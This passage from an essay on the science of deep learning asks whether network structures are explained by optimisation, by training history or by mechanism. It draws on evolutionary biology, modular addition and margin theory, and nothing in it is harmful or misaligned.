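A better argument for the mechanists is that very different processes can lead to the same result. In a long text, for example, the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. The linguist George Kingsley Zipf thought this pattern arose because people try to save effort when they speak. Benoit Mandelbrot turned the idea into equations, but Herbert Simon obtained a similar pattern from a model of random growth in which nobody optimises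 anything. The blog post *The eureka fallacy of optimization* uses this dispute to argue that anyone who explains something by optimisation must show that optimisation is happening.

The training program calculates which changes will reduce the loss and makes them, but this doesn't show that every structure in the network exists because it helped reduce the loss. Neurons that each represent several features can form by chance while the loss is falling, even when separate neurons would have done just as well.

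### Adding the history of training

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a trained model is a snapshot of a process, and that a science of AI should ask why the model developed a behaviour. They propose three increasingly demanding signs of progress: being able to predict a property before training ends, to redirect a training run that is going wrong, and eventually to design a procedure that reliably produces the properties researchers want.

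Biderman and colleagues consider these abilities necessary but not sufficient for understanding. Someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to earlier training runs, or find a good procedure by trying thousands of settings, without knowing why either worked. Researchers can already predict a large model's loss from its size and computing power, but this does not explain what the model learned.

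A derivation has an advantage over a fitted curve because it gives reasons that we can apply to untested conditions. But a prediction based on such reasons can be correct without establishing how the predicted structure arose. Biderman and colleagues praise Darwin's prediction that some moth must have a tongue long enough to reach the nectar of a Madagascan orchid, which lies at the end of a spur nearly 30 centimetres long. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later. Darwin's reasoning does not establish whether the tongue lengthened to reach the nectar, the spur lengthened to suit the tongue, or each drove the other.

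Some network structures can't be explained without their history. You can't tell from the finished linear network whether it learned about animals or canaries first. Whether BERT developed grammatical attention heads depended on how long a penalty suppressed them early in training. Saphra argues that neurons left over from an earlier stage also can't be explained without their history.

For other structures, such as the product of two weights in a linear network, the history of one run adds nothing to the explanation. Biderman and colleagues accept that researchers who compare many random starts treat the details of each start as noise, and ask only that they make this choice deliberately. They cite Curt Tigges and others, who found the same high-level mechanisms across model sizes and stages of training, even though the particular neurons involved kept changing. An explanation of the mechanism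 might therefore omit the history of each run, but explaining one neuron's role would require it.

Even when the training history is not part of the explanation, researchers need it as evidence. They can't know that training from different starting points leads to the same result unless they have observed this or proved that it will happen.

### Three questions about modular addition

Much of the disagreement disappears once we specify the question. For the transformers that learned modular addition, we could ask at least three.

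| Question | What answers it |
|---|---|
| Why do networks trained this way add numbers by using waves? | A comparison of waves with the alternatives, and evidence that training usually reaches waves |
| Why does this network use frequency 14 and not 15? | Its random starting weights, its sample of training pairs and the course of its training |
| How does this network add 5 and 4? | The waves, the neurons that combine them and the scores they produce |

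A mechanist is right that explaining how the network adds requires describing its parts and operations. Biderman and colleagues are right that only the training can account for frequency 14. Both claims are compatible with a derivation helping to explain why waves are common. Biderman and colleagues describe a similar confusion in research on which training examples are responsible for a model's behaviour. Some methods estimate what would happen if someone shuffled the data and trained again, while others estimate how each example affected this one model in its actual training run, and researchers often treat these as the same question.

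Philosophers of biology have argued about a similar distinction for decades. *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation* (Witteveen, 2019) defends Sober's claim that selection can explain why a trait is common in a population but not why any one individual has it. Suppose Rose only dates people with blue eyes. Her preference explains why all her partners have had blue eyes, but not why her current partner, Thom, has them, because he would have had blue eyes whatever she preferred. On this view, only inheritance and development can explain why one particular giraffe has a long neck.

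If the same were true of networks, a derivation could explain why a structure is common among them but never why a particular network has it. But the argument depends on a fact about living things that does not hold for networks. Helgeson (2015), in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions*, points out that both sides have to say what makes an organism in an imagined history the same individual as a real one. If selection had favoured short necks for many generations, different giraffes would have been born, so it is unclear what *this* giraffe would have been like. This problem doesn't arise for a runner who thinks "if only I had trained harder", because the runner existed before the training began.

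A researcher can save a network's random starting weights, train one copy with a penalty and another without it, and see what the same network would have become in each case. A derivation can therefore help explain why this particular transformer uses waves instead of memorised answers, if training leads to that solution from its starting weights. The derivation can't explain why the transformer uses frequency 14 instead of 15.

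Some philosophers reject Sober's claim even for animals. In *The negative view of natural selection*, Jonathan Birch argues that it relies on a flawed test of what is relevant to an explanation. Cheng, in *Organismic Traits and the Explanatory Scope of Natural Selection*, thinks the two sides are largely explaining different things, since one wants to explain the whole fact that an organism has a trait and the other only one contrast within that fact. Cheng also finds exceptions to Sober's claim, including cases where genes move between organisms without passing from parent to offspring. A bacterium can gain a trait this way during its life, which makes it more like a network in training than a giraffe is.

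Even after all the questions are clear, there is still disagreement over whether the margin explains why a network learns waves. Morwani and colleagues proved that the best network of waves has a much larger margin than their lookup table. But gradient descent follows the slope of the loss at the current weights, without comparing the two solutions, and a run that ends with waves may never have come near the lookup table. A critic can argue that the slopes along the way explain the result and that the lookup table's small margin is irrelevant.

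A defender can reply that the slopes lead to waves from many starting points because of the overall shape of the loss, which the derivation partly describes. This reply is convincing when nearly all paths lead to the lowest loss, as for the product of two weights, but much less so when they don't, as in the two-feature network without a bias. The critic's objection would also be weaker in biology, where the inferior variants often existed and left fewer descendants.

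### Sorting many individuals or changing one

Lewontin's 1983 distinction between transformational and variational explanations helps clarify this difference. In a transformational explanation, a group changes because each member changes. A group of stars of the same kind ages, for example, because each star ages in a similar way. In a variational explanation, the members differ and the group changes because some kinds become more common, even if no member changes. In Sober's example, every child in a classroom reads at the same level. The explanation is transformational if each child learned to read that well, and variational if the school admitted only children who already could.

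Darwin's theory is variational, while gradient descent is transformational because it changes a single network. The earlier network with one weight, which starts at 1 and should reach 3, can illustrate the difference. A variational version would have a very large population of these networks, whose weights follow a bell curve around 1 with a variance of 0.05. Each network would leave offspring in proportion to e⁻ᴸ, where *L* is its loss, and the offspring would inherit its weight exactly.

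| Step or generation | Weight under gradient descent | Average weight under selection | Variance left in the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.57 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 2.28 | 1.89 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 2.57 | 2.09 | 0.023 |

The weights in both columns climb towards 3, but selection slows down more quickly because it uses up the variation it depends on. It also needs the better variants to exist already. In a population of 1,000, the largest starting weight would usually be about 1.7, and without new mutations the average could never rise above that. Gradient descent can produce a weight of 1.8 even if no network had that weight before.

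Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, describe how training might be variational. A large network starts with a huge number of random patterns among its weights, and gradient descent strengthens the ones that reduce error and weakens the others. Unlike evolution, they add, training does not keep generating new variation on top of what it has already selected.

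Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin had found some evidence for such selection in 2018. They trained image classifiers, removed the smallest weights, returned the remaining weights to their starting values and trained again. Subnetworks with a fifth or less of the original weights often did as well as the full network. The same subnetworks did worse with new random starting values, so the starting values mattered. But the successful subnetworks still needed training, so selection among them cannot be the whole explanation.

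Whether the parts of a network compete depends on the network. Suppose a linear network has one input, one output and two hidden units, and its overall weight should be 4. One unit starts with input and output weights of 0.1 and the other with 0.2, so they contribute 0.01 and 0.04 to the overall weight. With very small training steps, both contributions grow by a factor of 80, to 0.8 and 3.2. Their ratio stays at 1 to 4, which in a population would be growth without selection.

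The network with an activation penalty, from the work on incidental polysemanticity, is different because usually only one of a feature's weights survives. That is a kind of sorting, so Erden and Faltings's description suits it well. But the surviving weight also changes in size and leaves no copies of itself, so the process is partly variational and partly transformational.

Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, compare the training of a network to the development of an organism and argue that selection acts on the population of algorithms that researchers publish. Each year's conference papers contain a variety of methods, later papers inherit some of them, and some methods become more common while others disappear. For instance, the ReLU activation function has largely replaced tanh.

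They use caffeine to show why history is needed. Caffeine is a molecule of 24 atoms that keeps people awake by occupying receptors meant for another substance. Chemistry explains how it does this, but to explain why such an unlikely molecule exists, they turn to the plants that evolved it as a defence against insects and the people who kept consuming it.

Kaznatcheev and Kording admit that their account is only qualitative, and nobody has yet identified what corresponds to a gene in it. Their account and a loss-optimal derivation also explain different things. Elhage and colleagues took the ReLU as given and derived how a network with one should arrange its features. The history of the field could help explain why researchers use ReLUs, but not why the features form a pentagon.

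### A known objective and unfinished training

In some ways, an optimality explanation is easier to test for a network than for an animal. A biologist has to guess what selection has been maximising, but a network's objective is written in its training code. Researchers can still make mistakes, as the mismatch between papers and code on grid cells showed, and the loss may be only part of what training favours.

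Researchers can also repeat the training. If a structure appears in all of 100 runs from independent random starts, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 per cent of such runs would lack it. That is strong evidence for an equilibrium explanation. Researchers can rarely get such evidence for the largest language models, because a single run is expensive. Biderman and colleagues warn that even broad findings about a model can change with the random start.

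A less convenient difference is that training often stops before it reaches a minimum, and sometimes there is no minimum to reach. Suppose a network has a single weight *w* and classifies one example, with a loss of ln(1 + e⁻ʷ). The loss keeps falling as *w* grows, but more and more slowly. If *w* starts at zero and the steps are very small, it reaches 6.9 after 1,000 units of time and only 13.8 after a million. Because *w* never settles, its final value depends on when the researcher stops training.

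The weight in this example has no equilibrium, but its sign does, since *w* becomes positive from any starting point and stays positive. Similarly, an equilibrium explanation of a network trained with cross-entropy and no penalty on its weights has to be about something that settles, such as the relative sizes of the weights. Even those can take a very long time to settle, as the slow growth of the margin in Lyu and Li's networks showed. A theorist who derives a structure from the largest possible margin therefore also has to show how close the network had come to that margin when training stopped.
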